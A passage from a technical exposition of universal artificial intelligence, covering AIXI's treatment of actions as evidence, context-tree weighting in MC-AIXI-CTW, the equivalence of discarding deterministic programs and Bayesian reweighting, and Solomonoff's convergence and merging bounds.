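The difference matters when the world contains agents similar to the one making the decision. Suppose an agent plays a single round with another agent, and each can cooperate or defect. The agent gives equal weight to two possible universes, one where each player cooperates with probability 0.9 and one where each cooperates with probability 0.1. Under the ordinary rule, the agent predicts that the other will cooperate with probability 0.5, whatever it does. If it counts its own action as evidence, cooperating raises the weight of the first universe to 0.9 and the prediction to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Defecting lowers the prediction to 0.18. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more reward whatever the other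 player does but both do better if both cooperate, the gap between these predictions can be enough to make cooperation look like the better choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own actions as evidence about the environment. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and an agent that follows it would update only on percepts, even if its hypotheses covered its own behaviour. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) extends both theories to agents that act repeatedly. It also notes that the agent's model must give every action a nonzero probability, because the agent cannot work out what would follow from an action with probability zero.

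Counting actions as evidence can also hinder learning. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant of AIXI that uses one universal mixture for the entire sequence of actions and percepts. They tested it on a very simple environment that copies the agent's action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the mixture's predictions never converge to the correct ones. The predictions of AIXI's usual mixture do converge, because the copying environment always gives the observed percepts probability 1, so the mixture's likelihood can never fall below that environment's prior weight.

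This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the troublesome sequences are incomputable and an adversary has to choose them. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that normalising the mixture removes the problem for deterministic environments, but whether it helps with stochastic ones is an open question.

### Low weights and zero weights

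If every environment is deterministic, each probability in the update rule is 0 or 1, and reweighting turns back into discarding. An environment that gave the percept probability 0 ends up with weight 0. The agent divides the weights of the others by the mixture's probability for the percept, which is now simply the total weight of the environments that got it right. In the earlier example with four programs, 0101… had weight 1/4 after the first bit, and the programs predicting a 1 next had a total weight of 3/8. Dividing 1/4 by 3/8 gives 2/3, the same as under the discarding rule. (With suitable prior weights the two rules also give the same predictions in stochastic environments, though this takes a separate argument.)

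The main practical difference is that an environment can recover from a low weight but not from a weight of zero. Suppose the agent considers two more environments with the same prior weight as A. In environment C the reward always comes, and in environment D it comes with probability 0.999. At the first step the reward fails to appear, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. C's weight drops to zero and stays there however many rewards follow. D's weight drops to 1/500 of A's, but each later reward nearly doubles it relative to A's, so after nine rewards in a row the two are about equal again.

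Such zeros violate Cromwell's rule, statisticians' advice not to give probability zero to anything that might be true. Aslanides mentions "Bayes Hell" as an informal name for the result, in which the truth is a hypothesis that the agent has permanently ruled out. Losing C does little harm to an agent with the universal prior. Its class also contains slightly more complex environments that behave like C but occasionally fail, and the missing reward does not rule these out. An agent with only a handful of hypotheses has no such alternatives to C.

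Neither rule can give weight to an environment that was not in the class from the beginning. Both multiply the old weight by some number, so an environment that starts at zero stays there, however well it would have predicted the percepts.

### Reweighting a huge class cheaply

A large class is therefore desirable, but updating its members one at a time soon becomes impractical. Veness and colleagues avoided this problem in MC-AIXI-CTW, the game-playing approximation of AIXI, by using context-tree weighting (CTW). This prediction method from 1995 reweights an enormous number of models exactly without listing them.

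The models are prediction suffix trees. The agent writes its history as a string of bits, and a tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One simple tree looks at the last bit. If it is a 1, the tree makes its prediction without looking further. If it is a 0, the tree also looks at the bit before it. It therefore has three leaves, one for each context it distinguishes, and each leaf holds a probability that the next bit will be a 1. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has so far led to $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimate for a 1 is

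$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate of the probability that the next bit is a one starts at 1/2 and rises to 0.875 after three ones and no zeros. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no tree gives any history probability zero, and MC-AIXI-CTW therefore never discards a tree.

The prior favours small trees, much as the universal prior favours short programs. A code describes each tree's shape by listing its nodes, with a 1 where the tree branches and a 0 where it stops. Leaves at the maximum depth need no symbol, since the tree has to stop there. A tree with a code of $n$ bits gets prior weight $2^{-n}$, and these weights sum to 1. If the maximum depth is 3, the tree with three leaves has the code 10100 and weight 1/32.

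There are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and each additional level roughly squares the number. MC-AIXI-CTW used depths between 32 and 96 in its games.

To handle them all at once, the method keeps a single full tree of the maximum depth $D$, with a count of zeros and ones at every node. Let $P_{\text{count}}(n)$ be the probability that the counting formula gives to all the bits seen in the context of node $n$. At the deepest nodes, the weighted probability $P_w(n)$ is just $P_{\text{count}}(n)$. At every other node it is

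$$P_w(n) = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n) + \tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1),$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two nodes below $n$. The first half stands for all trees that stop at this node and the second for all trees that branch. If one multiplies the formula out from the top of the tree to the bottom, the result is a sum with one term for each possible tree: its prior weight times its likelihood. The value at the top is therefore exactly the likelihood under the mixture. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the top to the bottom, so an update takes a number of operations proportional to $D$. Going through the trees one by one would take on the order of $2^{2^D}$.

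With a maximum depth of 1, we can check this by hand. There are only two trees, one that ignores the last bit and one that uses it, and each has prior weight 1/2. Suppose the agent sees 1, 0, 1, 0 after an initial 0. The tree that ignores the last bit groups all four bits in a single context, with two zeros and two ones, so its likelihood is $3/128$. The other tree has two contexts, with two ones after a 0 and two zeros after a 1. Each pair has probability $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$, so this tree's likelihood is $9/64$, or $18/128$. After only four bits, the tree that uses the last bit has $18/21$ of the weight, or about 86%.

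Veness and colleagues had to adapt the method for an agent that acts. They add the bits of each action to the history, so later predictions can use them as context, but they don't update the counts for those bits. Predictions are therefore conditioned on actions here too. Their final version also uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, which keeps the statistics for a reward bit, for example, separate from those for an observation bit.

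To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture and compares their rewards. Within each simulated future, it updates the trees as though the imagined percepts were real, so its plans can account for what it would learn. It undoes these updates before trying another future.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

Veness and colleagues recorded roughly how many cycles the agent needed to play at or near the best possible level. A cycle is one action and one percept.

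| Game | What makes it hard | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Tiger | A tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening for it gives the right answer 85% of the time | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | The agent does not know which moves are legal | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
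| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden, and the opponent plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent did not know the layout of the maze and could sense only its immediate surroundings and what was in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

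These were impressive results for 2010, but five million cycles is a lot of experience for a poker game with three cards. Veness and colleagues did not expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because predicting them well would need a very large tree and therefore too much data. They also had to make the agent try random actions while it was learning. In principle, an agent that plans with a mixture explores whenever the information is worth it, but working out when that is requires planning much further ahead than the program could.

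Kim and Lee's AIQI, a universal agent from 2026, avoids the search. Its hypotheses are rules that use the history and the action the agent is about to take to predict its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ steps. Once those steps have passed, the agent multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule gave to the actual return. Like actions, percepts help to predict the return, but the agent does not reweight the rules by how well they predicted the percepts. Since each return becomes known only after a delay, the agent runs several predictors in rotation. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally takes a random one.

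A working version, AIQI-CTW, uses context-tree weighting for these predictions. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a small grid world, with eight runs each. AIQI-CTW collected more reward in the same computing time on all three. The comparison favours an agent that doesn't search, because computing time was short and Kim and Lee limited MC-AIXI-CTW's search in the grid world to 40 simulated futures per action, down from the 500 that Veness and colleagues had used. With orders of magnitude more computation, MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three games optimally.

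## Why discarding and reweighting give the same predictions

Every program in the AIXI formula is deterministic, so no single program can express the hypothesis that a reward comes with probability 3/4. An agent that only discards programs can still predict such a reward with the right probability, because a stochastic environment corresponds to a large family of deterministic programs. As the agent discards the members that contradict its history, the total weight of the remaining programs in the family shrinks exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

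### Coin flips as part of a program

Suppose a stochastic environment is a machine that reads the agent's actions, prints percepts, and flips a fair coin whenever it needs to make a random choice. If the results of the flips are written on the machine's program tape beforehand, the machine and that sequence of flips together form a deterministic program. Other sequences give other programs, and the history contradicts some of them. The share of sequences whose programs are consistent with the history is the likelihood, which is the probability that the machine, with a real coin, would have printed the observed percepts.

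Environments A and B from the previous section, which give a reward with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4, respectively, show how this works. A can be a machine that reads one flip per percept and gives a reward if the flip is a 1. B reads two flips per percept and withholds the reward only if both are 0. The agent again sees two rewards and then none.

| Percept | Surviving flip strings of A | Surviving flip strings of B | Ratio of the shares, B to A |
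|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 to 2 |
| Reward | 1 of 4 | 9 of 16 | 9 to 4 |
| No reward | 1 of 8 | 9 of 64 | 9 to 8 |

For A, only the string 110 fits all three percepts. For B, three of the four possible pairs fit each reward and one pair fits the missing reward, so $3 \times 3 \times 1 = 9$ strings fit all three percepts. The final ratio of 9 to 8 matches the result from Bayes' rule.

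The universal prior produces this ratio without any extra rule, because the flips count toward a program's length. Suppose the labels that tell the universal machine to imitate A or B are 5 bits each. A's one survivor has 8 bits and weight 1/256, or 8/2048. B's nine survivors have 11 bits each and a total weight of 9/2048. Using more flips doesn't put B at a disadvantage, since each extra flip halves the weight of each program but doubles the number of programs. If B's label were one bit longer, all its programs would have half the weight, just as if B's prior in Bayes' rule were halved.

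Predictions for the next percept agree too. Three of the four ways to continue each of B's survivors lead to a reward, and one of the two ways to continue A's survivor does. The programs that predict a reward therefore hold a share of

$$\frac{9 \times \tfrac34 + 8 \times \tfrac12}{17} = \frac{43}{68} \approx 0.63$$

of the surviving weight. An agent that reweights gets the same figure by averaging 3/4 and 1/2 with weights 9/17 and 8/17.

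No fixed number of fair coin flips can produce an event with a probability of exactly 0.8. A machine can still ring a bell with that probability if it treats the flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and rings when the number is below 0.8. It compares the flips with the binary digits of 0.8, which begin 0.11001100, and stops at the first difference. This takes two flips on average, though there is no upper limit.

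Lower semicomputable environments are harder, because the machine can compute only estimates that rise toward the true probabilities. Levin found a construction that handles them, and *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a detailed version. Whenever the estimated probability of an output $x$ rises, the machine assigns more flip strings to $x$. It takes them from the strings already assigned to $x$ without its last symbol but not yet to any continuation. In the limit, the share of flip strings assigned to $x$ equals the probability of $x$. Some of these strings may never be assigned to a continuation of $x$, and on those the machine prints $x$ and then nothing more. Their share is the shortfall of the semimeasure at $x$, which is the probability of $x$ minus the total probability of its one-symbol continuations.

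The coin does not have to be fair. Sterkenburg proved that flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time give the same class of universal priors. The result holds for any computable source of flips that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, under a mild condition on the universal machine. Treating each bit of code as a fair flip is still a natural choice, but the principle of indifference looks less important than it did in the derivation from four principles.

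### The theorem in both directions

The universal prior involves all machines, not just the two in the example. Wood and colleagues proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's sums over programs and Levin's mixtures are the same set of priors. Each direction of the theorem has a short proof.

Start with a sum over programs. The universal machine $U$ prints something only if its program consists of a label $I(i)$ for some machine $T_i$, followed by a program $p$ for that machine. One can therefore group the programs by label:

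$$M(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}2^{-\ell(q)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)} = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

As before, the sums cover only minimal programs. The inner sum is $\nu_i(x)$, the probability that $T_i$ prints $x$ when its program consists of coin flips. The weights $w_i = 2^{-\ell(I(i))}$ add up to at most 1 because no label is the beginning of another. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure appears among the $\nu_i$ because some machine produces it from coin flips. The right-hand side is therefore a mixture of the kind Levin defined.

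The other direction starts with a mixture and constructs a universal machine that gives the same mixture. A label of $n$ bits always has weight $2^{-n}$, but the mixture may give an environment a weight such as 3/8. Wood and colleagues solve this by giving one machine several labels. For example, a label of 2 bits and another of 3 bits have a combined weight of $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$. If the weights are only lower semicomputable, new labels are added as the estimates rise, and one environment may need infinitely many. A standard theorem about codes guarantees that suitable labels exist, none of them the beginning of another, as long as the weights add up to at most 1. The new machine $U$ reads a label and then behaves like the machine it stands for. $U$ is universal because every machine has at least one label, and the sum over its programs is exactly the given mixture.

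The two sides can differ only for the empty string, before any symbol has appeared. A sum over programs gives it probability 1, while a mixture gives it slightly less because some semimeasures in the class start below 1. This difference doesn't affect predictions once the first symbol is known.

### Why a constant factor is not enough

Before 2011, researchers knew only that the two constructions agree up to constant factors, meaning that each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. This is enough for many proofs but does not make the predictions equal. Suppose one prior gives 0.06 to $x1$ and 0.03 to $x0$, and another gives 0.03 to $x1$ and 0.06 to $x0$. They agree up to a factor of 2, yet after $x$ the first makes a 1 twice as likely as a 0 and the second makes it half as likely.

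Such disagreements can persist however much data accumulate. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) proved that for every universal machine there is another one, and an infinite sequence, on which the predictions of the two never converge. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) had stated that the priors of any two universal machines converge to the same values, but Sterkenburg withdrew this claim in 2018. The sequence has to be very unusual, but it shows that a constant factor can affect predictions forever.

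The exact theorem establishes that every universal machine has *some* matching set of weights, and that every set of weights has some matching machine. It does not establish that the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, computed on a machine $U$, give the same mixture as the sum over the programs of that same $U$. Those two mixtures are only known to agree up to a constant, which may be why *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes them as just "closely related". An agent that discards programs on $U$ makes exactly the same predictions as one that reweights environments if the second agent takes its prior weights from the lengths of $U$'s labels.

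A looser definition of a universal prior requires only dominance. The prior must be lower semicomputable, and for each lower semicomputable semimeasure, it must give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. Every mixture of all these semimeasures satisfies this definition, but Wood and colleagues showed that some dominant priors are not such mixtures. To build one, take any dominant prior, halve the probability of every string with two or more symbols, and give the strings 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The result is still dominant, but no probability is missing at the first symbol. In a universal mixture, some probability is missing at every length because some programs stop there.

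No universal machine has this prior. But Sterkenburg's 2015 paper shows that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some non-universal machine, so an agent could still reach these predictions by discarding programs. Wood and colleagues note that dominance is enough to prove that predictions converge. They leave open whether the smaller class has any advantage.

### Environments that respond to actions

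The theorem concerns sequences that nobody influences, but Sunehag and Hutter rely on it when they discuss AIXI. They remark that acting on beliefs about deterministic computable environments is identical to acting on beliefs about a much larger class that includes random environments. Their remark requires a version of the theorem for machines that also read actions.

Half of the argument carries over easily to the version with actions. If we fix the agent's actions $a_{1:t}$ and count a program as a survivor when it prints $e_{1:t}$ in response, we can group the programs by label as before, and the inner sum becomes the likelihood $\nu_i(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$. This requires that the machine read no actions beyond $a_t$ before it prints $e_t$.

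The harder half is showing that such machines cover every lower semicomputable environment. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* states that the two forms of the prior agree up to a constant, but it does not construct a machine for an arbitrary environment. Wyeth and Hutter also state the agreement only up to a constant.

Levin's way of assigning flip strings seems to work for agents, however. For each possible action $a_t$, the machine can divide the strings that led to the earlier percepts among the possible next percepts. It makes a separate division for each action, so strings assigned under one action are still available under the others. Whichever action the agent takes, the probabilities of the next percepts never add up to more than the probability of the earlier ones, so there are always enough strings. If this is right, the exact theorem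 holds for agents too.

If we applied the original theorem directly to the combined sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ of actions and percepts, the agent would treat its own actions as evidence. One could try to remove this effect by keeping only each hypothesis's probabilities for percepts given the actions, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that these conditional probabilities need not be lower semicomputable, even if the probabilities for the whole sequence are. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) avoids this problem by defining the agent's prior as a mixture of environments from the start.

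### The same predictions from different beliefs

Even when an agent that discards and an agent that reweights always make the same predictions, their beliefs can differ considerably. If B is the true environment, the agent that reweights eventually becomes almost certain of B. The agent that discards eventually puts nearly all its weight on programs that begin with B's label (or the label of an equivalent machine). But it never becomes nearly certain of any program that fixes the next thousand percepts, because B's surviving weight is always spread over the possible outcomes of the flips still to come. The reward's probability of 3/4 is a property of this whole family of programs, not of any one program in it.

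Deterministic programs also specify what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which stochastic environments leave open. For example, a machine might have two levers that each pay out with probability 1/2. One way to build it is to read a flip at each step and pay out on a 1, whichever lever the agent pulls. Another is to pay out on a 1 for the left lever and on a 0 for the right. Both are the same stochastic environment, since the agent pulls only one lever per step. If the agent pulls the left lever and wins, the right lever would also have paid out in every surviving program of the first kind, but in none of the second. No history is evidence for one kind over the other, so the agent's answer about the right lever always depends on the lengths of the two labels, although that answer never affects which action is best.

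An agent's predictions do not determine its beliefs, even among stochastic environments. The average of A and B is also a computable environment, C, which behaves like A throughout or like B throughout, each with probability 1/2. One agent gives weights of 0.2 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.6 to C, and another gives 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C. Their mixtures are identical, so they will always make the same predictions, even though the second agent was initially twice as confident in B.

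The full universal prior can also be written with different sets of weights. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* shows that, for any standard list of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, the weights can be computable and add up to exactly 1. They can also be universal, meaning that they never fall below a fixed fraction of any other lower semicomputable weights. No computable weights are universal, so at least two different sets of beliefs lead to the same predictions.

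Sterkenburg calls the result of Wood and colleagues a representation theorem, after a theorem that the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. De Finetti considered an agent whose probability for a sequence of zeros and ones depends only on how many there are of each, not on their order. Such an agent predicts exactly as if the sequence came from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and its predictions determine how much prior belief it has in each possible bias. De Finetti took this as a reason to stop talking about unknown biases, since the symmetry in the agent's own probabilities is enough to give the same predictions. One can also read the theorem in the other direction, as showing what the agent has assumed about the world.

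Sterkenburg also prefers the second reading for Solomonoff's prior, although here the weights are not unique. On this reading, anyone who uses the prior assumes that a lower semicomputable process generates the data, and choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing prior weights for such processes. In a 2016 paper, he uses this reading against a popular defence of Occam's razor, which holds that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictor prefers simple sequences and provably converges to the truth in almost every case. In terms of mixtures, this amounts to the claim that a predictor which assumes a computable world does well if the world is computable. Any mixture over a countable class has the same kind of guarantee for its own class, so the convergence proof gives no special support to simplicity. This objection seems correct, though it doesn't rule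 out other arguments for assuming computability.

### Is Bayes' theorem redundant?

People who learn about Solomonoff induction after Bayes' theorem sometimes object that it doesn't use the theorem. Each program either matches the data or does not, so there seem to be no degrees of evidence and no place for a hypothesis such as "this coin lands heads 75% of the time". Some defenders of the method agree that it doesn't use the theorem. They say Solomonoff induction has its own way of updating, which makes Bayes' theorem redundant, and that it is merely reassuring that the two do not conflict.

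The coin-flip construction answers the objection without changing the original method. That method already contains a program for every sequence of tosses, and the family of programs belonging to the biased coin gives each sequence exactly the right total weight. If the coin were instead represented by only two programs, one that always prints heads, with weight 3/4, and one that always prints tails, with weight 1/4, the agent would give the first toss the right probabilities. But after one head it would be certain that every later toss will be heads, and after one head and one tail it would have no programs left. Programs could also print probabilities for the agent to use in Bayes' rule, which works but is unnecessary.

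Discarding hypotheses still follows Bayes' theorem, since it is the special case of reweighting for deterministic hypotheses. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for likelihoods between 0 and 1, because these emerge from counting the hypotheses that survive. Someone who thinks the world is deterministic underneath may find this more natural, since probabilities then summarize unknown details, while someone who believes in real chance can treat the coin flips as bookkeeping. Both views lead to the same predictions, so the predictions give no reason to prefer either.

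The two methods require very different amounts of computation, though. After 1,000 percepts, B has $4^{1000}$ possible flip strings, but an agent that reweights needs only one running product for B.

### When the two rules part

The equivalence depends on including every program behind each stochastic environment. An agent with limited memory might consider only programs of up to 100 bits. If B's label takes 20 bits, 80 are left for flips, enough for 40 percepts. After that, every program of this form has been discarded or has run out of flips, however well B predicts. A program that generates the flips from a shorter description could last longer, but most flip sequences have no such description. An agent that reweights can keep B indefinitely.

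Keeping a random sample of the family does not help for long. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 flip sequences for B at the start and discards those that the history contradicts. If B is true, the agent typically keeps about 57% of the remaining sequences after each percept, so it can expect to have about one left after 12 percepts.

The two rules can also give different predictions if the agent keeps only the shortest survivor. With the two 5-bit labels, A's survivor has $5+t$ bits after $t$ percepts and B's survivors have $5+2t$, so the shortest is always A's, even after a thousand percepts of which three quarters were rewards. This happens because B, as built here, uses more flips than it needs. A more efficient machine could produce the same probabilities with about 0.81 flips per percept on a typical history, and its shortest program would eventually be shorter than A's. The total weight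 of the survivors is the same for both versions of B if their labels are equally long.

Finally, the agent must use the weights. If it only counted survivors after the three percepts, B would have nine and A one, so the odds for B would be 9 to 1 instead of 9 to 8. Counting also favors machines that read flips they do not need. A machine that reads ten flips per percept and ignores nine of them is the same environment as A, yet after three percepts it has about 134 million surviving flip strings, while A has one.

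## How fast the mixture's predictions become accurate

An agent that discards programs and an agent that reweights environments make the same predictions if their starting weights match, so a guarantee for the mixture covers both. Solomonoff proved the main guarantee in 1978. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones. The mixture's total error over all time stays below a finite bound that depends only on the prior weight of the true distribution.

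### A bound on the total error

Leave actions aside for now, and let $\mu$ be the true environment, which produces the symbols $x_1x_2\ldots$ Recall that the mixture $\xi$ gives every string at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \geq w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \leq \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

Both probabilities are products of one-step predictions, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. Averaging the term for step $t$ over the possible next symbols, with their true probabilities, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d_t$ between the true prediction and the mixture's. Averaging over whole sequences then gives

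$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\Big] \leq \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound holds however long the sequence runs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the true environment has prior weight $2^{-100}$, the bound is $100\ln 2$, or about 69 nats, over all time.

For sequences of zeros and ones, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the true probability of a 1 and the mixture's. The expected squared errors therefore add up to at most $\frac12\ln(1/w_\mu)$. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states Solomonoff's result in this form. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound is about 34.7, so the expected number of steps at which the mixture is off by 0.1 or more is at most 3,470.

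These bounds are averages over sequences, so the error on some sequences could be much larger. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that such sequences are rare. They measured the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the mixture's and the true probabilities. The chance that the total error over all steps exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For $c=10$, that is less than 0.7%.

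Good probabilities also lead to good guesses. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) compares the mixture with a forecaster who knows $\mu$. The square roots of their expected numbers of errors differ by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w_\mu)}$, which is 11.8 for a weight of $2^{-100}$. If the informed forecaster's expected number of errors is a million, the mixture's is at most 1,024,000. If the informed forecaster's is only 100, the bound for the mixture is 474, which is much looser in relative terms. Leike found a better bound for cases where the true probabilities stay away from 1/2. In environment B, where a reward comes with probability 3/4, the same prior weight would give at most 277 extra errors, no matter how many steps follow.

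These results require the true environment $\mu$ to be in the class, because otherwise it has no prior weight $w_\mu$ to put into the inequality. For the universal mixture, $\mu$ only needs to be computable. The bound also depends on averaging over hypotheses, because according to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, an agent that relies on a single best hypothesis has a guarantee with $1/w_\mu$ in place of $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

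### When the errors come

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error, but errors may still occur late. Suppose the first $n$ observations are all ones. Hutter's 2007 paper shows that the universal mixture's probability for a zero at the next step is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. For most $n$ this is below $1/n$, but it rises whenever $n$ has a short description, because "print $n$ ones and then a zero" is then a short program. If each one stands for a sunrise, the mixture assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day $2^{20}$ than on a typical day around that time. The sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is finite, which limits how high and how frequent the peaks can be.

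A large bound can also be far too pessimistic once some data are in. In an example of Hutter's, every observation is the same picture, and the picture has a complexity of a million bits. The bound on the total error is then of the order of a million, although after one or two pictures anyone would expect the same one again. A second bound takes account of this. After $n$ symbols, the expected error still to come is at most

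$$\big(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu \mid x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest description of $\mu$ for someone who already has the data. Once the first picture has appeared, "the same again" is a complete description.

### Predictions about the whole future

Small errors in predicting the next symbol can add up, so accurate next-symbol predictions may not be enough for questions that depend on infinitely many observations, such as whether all ravens are black or how valuable a policy is over an unlimited future. Total variation distance is a stricter measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, including events that concern the entire future. One distribution merges with another if this distance, conditional on the data so far, goes to zero as the data grow.

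In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved what was apparently the first general result of this kind, according to *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007). If every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under the true distribution $P$, then, with probability one, $Q$ merges with $P$. A mixture $\xi$ that contains the true distribution $\mu$ meets this condition, because an event's probability under $\xi$ is at least $w_\mu$ times its probability under $\mu$. The observations need not be independent, and the environment may change over time or contain events that no later action can undo.

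However, merging can take arbitrarily long. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) gives the example of a class with two sequences, where one is all ones and the other is $n$ ones followed by zeros forever. Suppose the second is true and both have weight 1/2. The mixture predicts the first $n$ symbols perfectly, but throughout that time it gives probability 1/2 to a zero ever appearing, when the true probability is 1. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, the weights alone cannot bound how long merging takes.

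For forecasts of a fixed number of steps $h$, the total divergence is still bounded, by $h\ln(1/w_\mu)$, since each step falls within up to $h$ overlapping forecasts. An agent that looks 459 steps ahead, as with a discount factor of 0.99, would have a bound of about 32,000 nats instead of the 69 for one-step forecasts.

### A fair game between the truth and its rivals

Hutter's 2009 paper extends the Blackwell and Dubins theorem to any single alternative $\nu$ to the true environment $\mu$, whether or not $\nu$ meets the theorem's condition. The proof tracks the likelihood ratio $\nu(x_{1:t})/\mu(x_{1:t})$ as the data come in.

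Take environments A and B again, with B true. A reward multiplies the ratio of A to B by 2/3, and a missing reward multiplies it by 2. Since rewards come with probability 3/4, the average factor is

$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac23 + \tfrac14\times 2 = 1.$$

Each possible factor is the rival's probability for a symbol divided by the true probability. The average weights each factor by the true probability, so the true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the rival's probabilities, which is 1. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is called a martingale.

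A martingale that can never become negative converges to a finite value with probability one. If the ratio kept moving from below 1 to above 2 and back, a gambler could buy a stake whenever it was below 1 and sell whenever it was above 2. The gambler could never lose more than the price of one stake at a time, and so could make unlimited profits from a fair game, which is impossible.

If the ratio settles at a positive number, the factors that multiply it must approach 1, so the rival's predictions can no longer differ noticeably from the true ones. Hutter proved that, with probability one, either the rival's likelihood ratio to the truth goes to zero or its predictions about the whole future merge with the true ones. He did this by considering only the sequences on which the ratio has a positive limit and showing that the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies there.

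The ratio of A to B goes to zero even though its average stays at 1 forever. Rare runs in which A looks far better than B keep the average up. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. Similarly, a false hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming 100 times as likely as the truth.

The same limit applies to the ratio of the mixture's probability for the observations to the true environment's. The posterior weight of the true environment is $w_\mu$ divided by that ratio, so the chance that this weight ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%.

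### Good predictions without certainty

Three claims about the mixture sound alike:

- its predictions converge to the true ones;
- the weight of the true environment stays above zero;
- the weight of the true environment goes to one.

If the true environment is in the class, then with probability one the mixture's predictions converge and the true environment's weight has a positive limit, though that limit need not be one.

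In the simplest case, two hypotheses agree on everything the agent observes. Hutter describes two environments that behave identically after a first symbol of 1, but like coins with different biases after a 0. Suppose both give the first symbol the same probabilities and start with weight 1/2. After a 0, the weight of the true environment goes to 1. After a 1, it stays at 1/2 forever, yet every prediction is correct. Nobody could have merged the two hypotheses beforehand, because the first symbol determines whether they can be distinguished.

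Two hypotheses can also differ at every step without the data ever separating them. Suppose a coin is fair, and the rival hypothesis is that toss $t$ comes up heads with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2(t+1)},$$

which is 3/4 for the first toss, 2/3 for the second and 5/8 for the third. The expected evidence against the rival, added up over infinitely many tosses, is exactly half a bit. That corresponds to odds of only 1.4 to 1.

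The earlier example of two agents with identical predictions but different beliefs shows that the final weights may mean little. Their class contained A, B and C, the average of the two. If B is true, A's weight goes to zero, but C's likelihood approaches half of B's, so C keeps a positive weight. The agent that started with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on A, B and C ends up with a weight of 0.4 on B, while the one that started with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 ends up with 0.8.

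The class of all lower semicomputable environments contains such a C for any true environment, so an agent with the universal prior never becomes fully certain of the truth. But nearly all its weight ends up on environments whose predictions have merged with the true ones. That is enough for prediction, though the remaining uncertainty would matter more to someone who wanted to learn from the weights how the world works.

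### Only for the actions the agent takes

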